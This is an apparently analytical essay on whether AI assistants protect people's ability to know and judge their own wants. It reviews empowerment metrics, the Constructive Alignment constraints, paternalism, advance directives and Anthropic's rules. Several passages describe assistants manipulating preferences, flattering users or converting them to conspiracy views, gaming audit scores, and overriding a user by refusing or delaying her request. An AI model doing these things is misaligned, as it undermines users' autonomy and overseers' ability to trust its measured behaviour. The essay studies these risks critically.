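*Access* is a person's ability to find out and say what she wants. *Evaluation* is her ability to judge a want by her own standards and revise it. She can have one without the other. At midnight Mara knows she wants another video, but she may be too tired to weigh that want against its effect on the next day. She may be able to judge her job's pay and her colleagues by standards she is happy with, but unable to find out whether she wants to leave. Her upbringing may have weakened both abilities when it comes to studying, by keeping her from noticing any curiosity and from questioning her lack of interest.

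With this target, the assistant would not have to decide whether Mara's indifference to study is authentic. It could tell her what an evening class involves, ask how she came to her view, and accept her answer. It would also have a reason not to persuade her that five hours' sleep is enough, even if that would end her morning regrets and leave her more satisfied. Its mistakes about what she wants would do less harm, because she could correct them as long as she can still tell what she wants and whether it is worth wanting.

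But the target gives no reason to prefer one default for the video player on a given night, because one night with either will barely change Mara's abilities.

### Who has proposed this

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that a system can do what people intend and still harm them in the long run. It defines agency as freedom from domination and the capacity to seek out goals and actions in the future, and proposes penalising a system for actions likely to reduce it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a danger closer to losing the ability to judge one's own wants, in which an AI delegate pursues a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it.

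Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, hold that each person has to discover her values for herself, so an assistant that replaces her value judgments with its own may disempower her however good its judgments are. They call the capacity to sense what matters to oneself *valueception*. They measure outcomes instead of this capacity, because someone can act against her values with all her abilities intact, for example by letting an assistant draft a public comment that misstates her view. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't lost power in their sense, because she didn't need that skill to know what matters to her or to act on it.

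In research on persuasion, *autonomy preservation* has a narrower meaning. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of work on persuasive language models, adopts a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses arguments that a person can inspect, so she understands how and why her beliefs changed and comes to endorse the new ones. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions. Using only rational persuasion protects her ability to evaluate while someone is trying to change her mind, but it doesn't help her find out what she wants. Jones and Bergen also accept that there may be no sharp line between the two, and mention the selective use of facts. Mara, for example, could explain how her colleague's reports changed her mind without knowing what he had left out.

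The same term can also mean something much easier to test. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, scores autonomy preservation by whether an agent stays within its assigned scope, asks for confirmation, lets the user intervene and refers decisions to her when it should. If Mara decided to resign only because of an agent's opinion of her manager, the agent could help her do it and still score well on all of these, as long as it asked her to confirm.

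Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, proposes changing how an AI system models its user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI systems to learn people's objectives while remaining uncertain about them, and he understands those objectives as preferences over whole future lives. Wright imagines someone who refuses a treatment she needs because she fears the pain, although she knows she ought to have it. A system designed to satisfy her preferences might infer that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A system that models her as an autonomous agent in Immanuel Kant's sense would first respect her refusal, then try to help her overcome her fear.

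Both systems might begin by comforting her, so the difference would show only if comfort didn't work. Wright's example also assumes access, since the patient already knows what she ought to do. Kant thought respect was owed to the capacity to act out of respect for moral law. That capacity is narrower than the capacity to judge a want by one's own standards, which for Mara include whether a job bores her.

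A less demanding idea is to give people time and safety to work out what they want, and to keep their options open while they do. People would then decide when AI should take part in their thinking, rather than competition between developers setting the pace. A similar idea, sometimes called minimally paternalistic help, is to expand what a person is able to do, without taking a view on what she should want. Both protect conditions that access and evaluation depend on. But this may not be enough for Mara, since she has already had years to consider study and nobody has stopped her from enrolling.

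### The capability approach

Sen and Nussbaum argue that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, a view known as the *capability approach*. Gabriel discusses it as a possible basis for aligning AI with people's interests, and notes that measures based on it have found some acceptance across cultures.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a formal model of what it means for an AI system to assist someone:

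b = f(x; s, c)

x stands for a person's resources, c for her characteristics and s for the conditions of her society. The function f is a way of using the resources, and b is what she ends up doing and being. Her freedom is the set of every b she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them. If Mara wants to take an evening class, x includes the fee and information about the course, c includes how well she reads, and s might include whether employers let people leave at five.

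London and Heidari object to models that count any help towards a user's goal as assistance, because the goal may be trivial or have little to do with her well-being. They want assistance to help people form, pursue and revise a life plan of their own. Forming and revising a plan clearly require evaluation, and probably access too. However, the model holds c constant, so if a year with an assistant left Mara less able to judge her own plans, the loss would appear in the model only if somebody measured her characteristics again.

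Nussbaum protects evaluation more directly by including *practical reason* among her ten core capabilities. This is the ability to form an idea of a good life and think critically about how to live. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) argues that opaque automated decisions can inhibit this capability. But the other nine capabilities could conflict with it. An assistant that managed Mara's diet and sleep without consulting her might improve her health while giving her less to reason about.

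### Constructive Alignment

The most detailed attempt to turn such protections into constraints on a system is *Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran that criticised extreme caution about changing people's preferences. It starts by assuming that preferences have layers, that they change over time, and that people construct them partly by interacting with their surroundings.

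Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers. Mara's short-term want is to watch another video. Her instrumental goal is to be asleep by half past twelve so that she can work the next day. Her identity includes a commitment to being someone her colleagues can rely on, and abstract values such as security or benevolence underlie that commitment.

The model uses five variables at each time t:

- x_t is the state of the world, including Mara's circumstances.
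- θ_t is her preference state, with all four layers.
- b_t is what she believes about the world.
- a_t is the system's action, such as the next video it picks.
- m_t is the structure of the interaction, such as whether videos start automatically.

Together they determine how likely each next state is:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Carroll and colleagues included beliefs in θ. Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs separately, so they can set one limit on changes in taste and another on misinformation. They also separate a_t from m_t because the system learns to choose its actions (a_t), while designers and institutions decide how the interaction works (m_t).

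The sequence of states and actions over the whole period is a trajectory, τ. The system tries to increase its estimate of Mara's true well-being over τ, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

| Constraint | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays within a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | looking back at the end, the person has little wish that things had gone differently |
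| Bounded influence | Σ Δ_θ(t) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t | her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t), for each belief that feeds into her preferences | the system is not expected to make those beliefs less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | none given | the less certain the system is about her preferences, the more it keeps her options open |

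In the first row, s_t combines the state of the world with her beliefs, and γ can give distant conflict less weight. In the second, θ_T is her preference state at the end. In the third,

Δ_θ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

which is the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀. The baseline might be a system that does very little or, for an educational system, a human tutor.

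Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measures, the tolerances or the baseline, and they describe the constraints as one possible set. A developer would have to choose all of these before the framework could rule out any particular policy.

### Can the other constraints repair endorsement?

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. The system may have shaped the preferences a person judges by when looking back, as it did with the converted Bob. The question is whether the other four constraints prevent this.

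Inner coherence doesn't protect a person's ability to know and judge their own wants, and it can even make matters worse. Suppose Mara's short-term wants favour video with a probability of 0.8 and her longer-term commitments favour it with a probability of 0.1. If we measure conflict by the gap between the two, it is 0.7 a night, or 7 over ten nights without discounting. With a tolerance of 5, the assistant has to reduce the conflict. It could make the videos less tempting, lowering the first probability to 0.5, or weaken her commitments, raising the second to 0.4. Either change brings the total down to 4, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

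Epistemic integrity is more useful. It would rule out converting Bob with false stories or telling Mara that most adults need only five hours' sleep. But it covers only factual error. The reports from Mara's colleague might make each of her beliefs about other jobs more accurate while giving her a one-sided picture. Flattery, repetition and warmth can also change what someone wants without changing any belief that a researcher could check.

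Bounded influence comes closest to solving the problem. If the system can't move Mara's preferences far from where they would have been without it, she will look back at the end as nearly the same person she would otherwise have been, so her endorsement means more. But the same limit would apply if she came to love studying, because the formula measures how far her preferences move and not how they were changed. A developer could allow more change by choosing an enthusiastic tutor as the baseline, but would then have to decide which tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when existing preferences reflect structural harm, as Mara's view of study may.

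The formula also has some odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences change, but Δ_θ(t) measures the whole gap that has opened up by time t. If Mara's wish for sleep would have stayed at 0.6 on some scale and δ_max is 0.1, the assistant could lower it to 0.5 in one night and then hold it there. A change also uses more of the budget B the longer it lasts. A gap of 0.1 that lasts 100 nights uses 10 units, as does a gap of 0.5 that lasts 20. A system running out of budget would therefore have an incentive to undo a lasting change, even one Mara was glad of.

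Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to talk Mara firmly into leaving her job or into staying. If she would otherwise have been undecided, her average preference is the same whether or not the assistant does this, so Δ_θ is zero even though the assistant has made up her mind for her.

Small shifts in preference can also matter when someone is nearly indifferent between two options. For example, Mara might slightly prefer spending Fridays with her sister to staying in and talking to the assistant. The assistant is always pleasant and never says anything false, and after a few weeks she slightly prefers staying in. Her preferences have barely changed, her beliefs are as accurate as before, the layers of her preferences conflict no more than they did, and she is content when she looks back. But she now spends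 less time with her sister, who is the person most likely to tell her when she is wrong.

Empowerment under uncertainty might cover this case. Kanwal and Tran say that a system should not narrow a person's "evaluative or epistemic flexibility" while it remains very uncertain about what she wants. This comes close to protecting her ability to evaluate her wants, but it is the only constraint without a formula. It also weakens as the system becomes more confident, and the system can become more confident by making a person's preferences simpler and more predictable. For example, the system would have little doubt about what Bob wants once he is firmly converted.

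A developer could also consider the person's views at more than one time. Kanwal and Tran mention judging endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, though this helps little if the influence began before that period. Mara could say in advance which changes she would welcome, and the system could compare the actual changes with both that statement and her later view. She might still refuse changes that she would have been right to accept.

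### Counting options in bits

In research on AI, *empowerment* usually has a technical meaning, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is what Mara does and S is the later state. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she might act. If Mara can reliably reach any of eight outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With two outcomes it is 1 bit. If she has two buttons and each produces the other's result 11% of the time, her empowerment falls to about half a bit.

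Empowerment is an attractive objective because an assistant can increase it without knowing what someone wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants on a related quantity, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later. The method needs no reward function, so it avoids the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

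But the number doesn't measure whether Mara can judge between her options. Suppose eight evening courses are open to her, and an assistant convinces her that none of them is for people like her. She can still reach all eight by filling in a form, so her empowerment is still 3 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the maximum measures her situation and doesn't predict what she will do.

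They also prove that a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any goal they might have. A screen that Mara can set to any of 1,024 colour schemes gives her 10 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would give her that screen rather than a page where she can enrol in any of the eight courses.

Another of their results concerns how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from what happens. Suppose the player's buttons are crossed, so that "stop" starts a video and "play" switches the player off. Someone who knows about the fault can work out what Mara was trying to do from what the player does, just as well as if the buttons worked, but she never gets what she wants.

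Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does take goals into account. Drawing on Sen, they consider a wide range of goals that a person might have, and estimate for each one the probability C that she would attain it if she tried:

power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Without their discount for delay, eight goals that Mara is sure to attain give 3 bits, while eight that she has an even chance of attaining give log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit, the same as two certain ones. The estimates can account for human limitations. If Mara would give up halfway through a confusing application form, C is lower, and the assistant has a reason to explain the form to her.

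Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid estimating what people want, because goals change and are hard to infer. Their measure therefore covers Mara's power to study if she wanted to, but not whether she could discover that she wanted to, so discouraging her would leave the measure unchanged.

One could try to extend empowerment to a person's future preferences, as Kanwal and Tran's remarks suggest, by measuring how much her present actions affect what she will want. But this wouldn't measure how well she can evaluate those wants. If Mara had a machine with eight buttons, each of which gave her a different overwhelming desire, she would score 3 bits even if she had no reason for any of the desires.

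### Whether anyone can define manipulation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that better formulas will solve this. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people's ordinary ideas of empowerment and manipulation depend on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's wants have no earlier causes. If Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, people trace the act back to Bob's will and call it manipulation. But Bob's wants have earlier causes too, as everyone's do, and the better an observer can predict someone, the harder it is to say which of her actions start with her.

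Byrnes wants a definition precise enough to guide an AI far more capable than people, and he finds problems with each of the several candidates he reviews. One compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling her a plain fact can change what she wants. Another requires the AI to be indifferent to what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well, but that an AI can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether she understands, and what she understands affects what she wants. A third lets people judge which conversations are good, but he argues that an AI could gradually shift the culture those judgments come from. He adds that such judgments should at least be made in advance, since a brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed, which is also a direct objection to judging endorsement from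 θ_T.

He is less dismissive of another proposal, under which an AI gives a person good counsel if it moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulates her if it moves her away from that conclusion. His main problem with the proposal is that he has no idea how to train an AI to aim at this. He also asks whether such reflection would have a definite result, and whether the person would stay sane.

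John Wentworth replies in the comments that a good definition probably exists. He argues that an intelligent system solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the part working on one problem kept taking over the others. Any successful intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other. Wentworth admits that this argument doesn't show what the solution is. Byrnes answers that a mind isn't made of separate parts in that sense. For example, someone hurrying to dry a wool sweater before an evening out doesn't shrink it on the hottest setting, because she still has in mind that she wants to look nice. Wentworth responds that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

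Access and evaluation can still be coherent ideas even if Byrnes is right about manipulation. They concern whether Mara can notice a want, give reasons for it and drop it when the reasons fail. Like the ability to read, these abilities can be real even though they have causes. His argument is a stronger objection to the claim that a particular conversation left her judgment free, because that claim requires separating influence that works through her judgment from influence that bypasses it. But he is worried about a future system that searches for gaps in any definition it is given, and a rough definition may still be good enough for auditing an assistant that nobody has trained to exploit it.

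### An ideal of the reflective life

Critics can object that this target isn't neutral because it favours people who examine their wants and keep them open to revision. Many people live good lives without doing this. Someone may follow her parents' faith without questioning it, or think that the point of a promise is to stop asking whether she still wants to keep it.

One reply comes from the capability approach, which treats capabilities as freedoms. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum on whether people exercise them: "the choice is theirs". An assistant can protect Mara's ability to question her upbringing without making her question it. The ability is also useful to people with very different ideals. A woman considering a convent needs to know whether she wants that life, and to judge whether her reasons are good, as much as someone considering a career in banking does.

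This answers only part of the objection. Once she has taken a vow of obedience, the woman may not want an assistant that keeps her able to reconsider, because she values the vow partly for being hard to reverse. Mara faces a small version of this problem if she asks at noon for the player to lock at midnight. The lock enforces her considered judgment at noon by preventing her from revising it later. The definition doesn't settle whether protecting evaluation means respecting the lock or keeping a way around it.

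Somebody also has to decide which abilities to protect. Sen has repeatedly declined to fix a list of capabilities, and *Measuring justice in machine learning* points out that the capability approach becomes impractical if people can't agree on one. Choosing to protect the abilities to know and judge one's own wants is a value judgment, but a more modest one than deciding that Mara ought to want sleep, because she can use both abilities to reject the assistant's view, including its view that they matter.

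### People who would rather not reflect

Some people don't want to think about what they want. Mara might tell the assistant to choose her films, her holiday and even her next job, because deciding makes her anxious. Refusing would annoy her and would arguably be paternalistic.

For most decisions, the assistant can do as Mara asks. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority. They judge deference by whether it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. If Mara lets the assistant pick a film and dislikes it, she has lost an evening and learned something about her taste.

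The harder cases are those in which an ability gradually weakens from disuse. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a user who slowly hands over her judgment to a system. She stops working out her own reasons, finds it harder to tolerate indecision, and no longer consults people who might disagree. She may be entirely satisfied, but if she later wanted to make her own decisions again, she might no longer know how, which would make her choice not to reflect difficult to reverse.

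An assistant could reduce this risk without making Mara write at length about every holiday. It could ask for her first impression before giving its own, which *AI and My Values* (2026) suggests as one way to keep people thinking. It could also occasionally tell her how many of her recent decisions it had made. She might find even this irritating and switch it off. If she understands what she may be giving up, the case for overruling her is weak, though letting the assistant decide for her may make that harder to understand.

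### Measures that a system can game

To protect access and evaluation, developers would need to measure them, but a system rewarded for a high score may learn to raise the score without protecting these abilities. Approval is a poor measure because users tend to give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. Asking Mara whether she feels in control wouldn't be much better, since an assistant could learn to make her feel that way. It could also supply her with reasons if developers counted the reasons she gives, or unsettle views she had good reason to keep if they counted how often she changes her mind.

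Even sincere help with knowing one's own wants can replace the ability it is meant to support. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people compared two charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and one that a language model had inferred from their conversations. Five preferred the model's chart. They may have recognised something true that the survey had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident account with an explanation for every score. *AI and My Values* reports that participants changed how they understood themselves after reading such explanations. A developer who counted agreement with the model as better self-knowledge would reward recognition and deference equally.

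The usual reply is to keep the measure out of training and use it only to audit finished systems, which removes the direct incentive to game it. But if a company builds twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best audit score, it is still selecting for the score, and that version may have scored best because of a flaw in the test. Changing the tests regularly and letting outsiders run them would make this less likely. Any target can be gamed, including satisfaction and health, so the risk is a reason to avoid giving a system a single number to maximise rather than a special reason to reject this measure.

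### What a valid measure would need

A valid measure would have to test what people can do without the assistant. It would also have to test access and evaluation separately, because an assistant could improve one while weakening the other.

To test access, researchers could ask people which of several free evening classes they would enjoy, assign them at random, and compare their predictions with how much they enjoyed the classes they attended. Random assignment matters because people who choose a class may talk themselves into liking it. Someone with good access should predict her own enjoyment better than a stranger who knows only her age and job.

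Evaluation is harder to test, since researchers can't assume that any particular want is the right one to end up with. They could instead ask each person beforehand what should and shouldn't count in a decision, then check whether the person's choices follow those standards. Mara might say that pay should affect her choice of job and that the order of the advertisements should not. Researchers would later give her a true and relevant fact about pay in one choice, and change only the order of the advertisements in another.

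Suppose that at the start of such a study, 60% of people change their choice after learning a relevant fact and 10% change it when only the order changes, a gap of 50 points. If a year later the gap has fallen to 20 points among people the researchers assigned to use an assistant, but is still 50 among those who went without, the assistant has probably weakened its users' judgment. Changing one's mind more often doesn't necessarily widen the gap, because changes for irrelevant reasons narrow it, and nobody is marked down for keeping an unfashionable want.

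The assistant could still have influenced people's standards, so researchers should record those standards before anyone uses the assistant and compare them between the groups later, without assuming that every difference is harmful. *Situating Vulnerability* suggests also looking at the process, including whether a person had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. Interviews could cover some of this, such as whether she had talked to anyone who thought she was making a mistake.

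Such a test would work only for groups. A developer could learn that an assistant tends to weaken people's judgment without knowing whether it had weakened Mara's. She might ignore a fact about pay for a good reason, such as having just learned that her favourite colleague was staying.

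## What a system should do when it remains in doubt

After a bad day, Mara asks her assistant at eleven at night to email her manager that she is leaving her job. In March she wanted to change jobs, but by April she no longer did. Even with this history, the assistant can't predict whether she will stand by her request in the morning. It still has to choose a response, which could be to do nothing.

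| Action | With Mara's email | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | sends it | the request is clear or easy to undo | she can't take the email back |
| Ask | checks that she wants it to go tonight | she knows the answer | she answers in the mood in which she asked |
| Delay | waits until breakfast and checks again | waiting costs little | some chances expire overnight |
| Keep options open | offers to ask the manager for a talk about her role | a smaller step would serve most of her purpose | it isn't what she asked for |
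| Hold her to an earlier instruction | reminds her that she once said never to let her resign at night | she foresaw this situation | she may have changed her mind for good reasons |
| Refuse | won't send it at all | the harm would be grave | the assistant's judgment replaces hers |

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 70% chance that Mara will endorse having sent the email. Sending it is worth 5 units to her if she does and -10 if she doesn't. Leaving it unsent is worth 0. Answering a question is worth -1 because of the time and irritation involved.

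comply: 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5

ask, if her answer is reliable: 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5

Asking is worth more because the assistant then sends the email only if she will endorse it. But her answer may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability e, whichever way the truth lies, the assistant sometimes sends an email she will regret and sometimes holds back one she wanted:

ask: 0.7(1 − e) × 5 − 0.3e × 10 − 1 = 2.5 − 6.5e

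If 20% of answers are wrong, asking is worth 1.2. At 30% it is worth 0.55, slightly more than complying, and above about 31% it is worth less. Even with reliable answers, asking is the best choice with these values only when the chance of endorsement is between 20% and 90%. Above 90% the assistant should send the email without asking, and below 20% it should leave the email alone.

The formula assumes that Mara is as likely to say no by mistake as yes. But at eleven at night, still angry, she might answer "Are you sure?" with yes regardless of what she will think tomorrow. The assistant would then send the email in every case, and asking would only subtract a unit, leaving a value of −0.5. A delay can help because she may be calmer when she answers. If waiting until breakfast and asking then subtracts 1.5 units in all, and her answer is wrong only 10% of the time, the delay is worth 1.35.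 If the email were a job application due at midnight, though, waiting would have the same effect as refusing to send it.

A smaller step can do better still. Suppose an email asking for a talk about her role is worth 3 if she would have endorsed leaving and −2 if she wouldn't. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, and the assistant doesn't need a reliable answer to achieve it. The assistant should offer her this email rather than quietly send it in place of the other, because it would go out under her name.

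### What the calculation leaves out

If the 70% figure comes from ten similar requests, seven of which Mara stood by, the true rate could easily be 60% or 80%. Complying is worth −1 at 60% and 2 at 80%, so ten cases are too few to tell whether the assistant should send the email. The assistant could also make Mara more likely to stand by the request by telling her at breakfast how brave she had been, which would raise the figure.

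Somebody also has to set the values. If an email Mara regrets counts as a loss of 5 units instead of 10, complying is worth 2, while asking is worth only 1.5 when her answers are wrong 20% of the time. A developer who thinks leaving a steady job is reckless will enter a large loss, and the assistant will then hesitate over resignations. Mara could set the values herself, but her choices might depend on the time of day and her mood.

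Her right to choose badly is harder to include in the calculation, which treats her request as evidence of what she will later endorse. Suppose she says, "I may well regret this, but send it." Her warning lowers the chance of endorsement, perhaps to 60%, and the assistant should now leave the email unsent, according to the calculation. Yet the warning also shows that she understands the risk, which most people would take as a reason to respect her decision.

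A developer could add a penalty for overruling her. With a penalty of 3, doing nothing is worth −3 and sending the email is worth −1, so the assistant sends it. But people who disagree about whether to overrule her will also disagree about how large the penalty should be. Someone who thinks the decision is simply hers will reject any finite penalty, because a large enough predicted regret would outweigh it.

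The calculation also covers only one evening. An assistant that asked before every action would exhaust Mara's patience, and Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that answering its questions might make her check its work less carefully. Over a year, its habits could also affect her ability to know and judge what she wants.

### Instructions given in advance

At noon, Mara asks the assistant to lock the video player at midnight. At midnight, she asks it to unlock the player. Her noon request is a small *Ulysses contract*, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He told the sailors to ignore him if he begged for release. The assistant has to decide whether Mara's earlier request still binds her.

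Psychiatry has the most experience with such instructions. In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person states while well how others should treat her in a crisis. Someone with bipolar disorder might name the drugs she can tolerate, or the friend who should look after her bank card. In a few directives, called *self-binding*, the person asks clinicians to admit her to hospital during a manic episode even if she objects at the time.

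People do write directives when they get help. In 2006, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues reported a trial with 469 Americans who had severe mental illnesses. Of those offered a session with a trained helper, 61% completed a directive or appointed someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of those who got only written information.

The evidence that planning ahead reduces compulsory treatment is mixed. In a British trial published by Claire Henderson and colleagues in 2004, 13% of people who had agreed a crisis plan with their clinicians later underwent compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those in the control group. A larger trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues in 2013 found almost no difference (18% with a plan and 20% without), though the researchers reported that some clinics had not fully carried out the plans. In a French trial published by Aurélie Tinland and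 colleagues in 2022, people who had experienced mental illness themselves helped patients write directives. Over the following year, 27% of those patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group.

These trials show that knowing a person's earlier wishes can help clinicians avoid force. They don't show when clinicians may use force on the strength of an earlier wish, because the plans mostly recorded preferences and did not authorise anyone to overrule the patient. The best evidence on that question is what patients think. In a survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain, which Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% favoured self-binding directives. Most of these supporters gave as their reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. However, they presumably answered while fairly well and might answer differently when ill, just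 as Mara might say one thing at noon and another at midnight.

The psychiatric case is persuasive because clinicians can recognise mania by its symptoms, such as days without sleep. They don't have to infer that a patient is ill because she now disagrees with her directive. At midnight, Mara is only tired. If the assistant's only evidence that her judgment has failed is that she wants the player unlocked, it would be assuming that the noon instruction has authority over her midnight request.

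Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. His mind is still sound, but his ideals have changed. His wife may still feel bound, because she gave her word to the younger man. But if such promises were always binding, people who relied on them could never act on a later change of ideals.

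So an earlier instruction has the most authority when the person foresaw her later objection, when something other than the objection shows that her judgment is impaired, and when the instruction doesn't bind her for long. The player lock meets the first and last conditions. It also does little harm if it is a mistake, and Mara could have agreed to a gentler version at noon, such as a lock that opens ten minutes after she asks. An instruction never to mention further study would be much harder to justify, because it would never expire and she could not know what might interest her later.

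### Soft and hard paternalism

To hold Mara to her noon instruction, the assistant has to frustrate what she wants now. If it does so for her own good, this looks like paternalism. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds. A *soft* paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or for long enough to find out whether it is. A *hard* paternalist also interferes with choices that people make freely and with their eyes open. (Some writers call nudges soft paternalism because they are mild, which is a different distinction.)

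In 1859, John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn him and then let him decide.

The 30% chance that Mara will regret her email combines two possibilities. She may be drunk or believe that the assistant is only saving a draft, in which case a soft paternalist could approve of a delay. Or she may understand exactly what she is doing and regret it anyway, as people sometimes regret jobs and marriages. Refusing to send the email for that reason is hard paternalism, even if the prediction is accurate. The assistant therefore needs to know why she might regret the email as well as how likely she is to do so.

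Feinberg thought the standard for counting a choice as voluntary should be higher when the choice is more dangerous or harder to undo. This fits common practice, since nobody checks whether Mara is calm enough to choose a film. But soft paternalism can justify a lot of interference if the standard is loose. On some theories of authenticity, Mara's indifference to study isn't her own. An assistant that adopted one of those theories could press courses on her for years and describe it as finding out what she really wants. Soft paternalism stays modest only if the tests of voluntariness are basic ones, such as whether she knows the facts, is sober and is free from threats.

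It also matters whether the assistant is preventing something or declining to help. Mara can send an email herself in a minute if the assistant won't, but she can't watch if it controls the player and won't unlock it. The more of her accounts and devices it runs, the more often its refusal to help will also prevent her from acting.

### Standards for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than try to work out which of Mara's preferences to satisfy. In their view, other systems should meet the standards of their own roles, and everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. They doubt that a reward function can capture Mara's values. They also point out that her preferences change and depend on context, and that when those preferences conflict, it is unclear what it would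 mean for a system to match them. They think learned reward functions suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale.

A good human secretary, asked at eleven at night to send a resignation, would probably offer to hold it until morning, but send it if told to. She wouldn't need a theory of what her employer truly wants. Considering a system's role can also help distinguish between cases with the same scores. Bob and Diana had identical scores, but encouraging people to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, whereas turning users into conspiracy theorists is not part of a video recommendation system's job.

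However, holding the email seems to be good practice because hasty resignations tend to hurt people, which is a claim about their interests. A rule that the secretary must send whatever she is told to send would rest on a different view, that it matters more for people to have their orders followed. Role-based standards therefore shift the choice between such views to the people who write the standards.

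Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a rough view of people's interests is enough, and that people who disagree about welfare can still agree that assistants shouldn't flatter or deceive. That seems right for many rules, but less so for rules about reliance on an assistant, which some people regard as a loss of independence and others as the purpose of having help. Doctors and lawyers also have long traditions to guide them, while the role of a general-purpose AI assistant is only a few years old, and so far the companies that sell assistants have largely defined it.

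OpenAI has compared its rules with public opinion. A model ranked answers according to the company's rules, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall agreement is useful evidence that the rules aren't eccentric. But agreeing with the results of rules a company has already written gives people much less say than negotiating the rules would.

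### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic announced in January 2026 and uses in training, says that to be helpful, Claude should consider a user's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it, and the standards she would take for granted. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions within her own life and give weight to her long-term flourishing. The document gives no formula for combining these considerations because Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to setting strict rules.

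In one of its examples, a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. It should also ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and it shouldn't go too far in guessing what someone "really" wants. For Mara's email, this seems to mean that Claude should suggest waiting until morning, then send it if she insists.

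Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

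The test of reflection has a familiar weakness, since a person who has relied on an assistant for years may endorse relying on it partly for that reason. Besides this test, Anthropic directs Claude to what people have learned about being good for one another, including that flattery and isolation do damage and that moralising is disrespectful. These standards for a role include a view of what is good for people, as one would expect from the objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges the tension with autonomy and says that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question.

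### OpenAI's Model Spec

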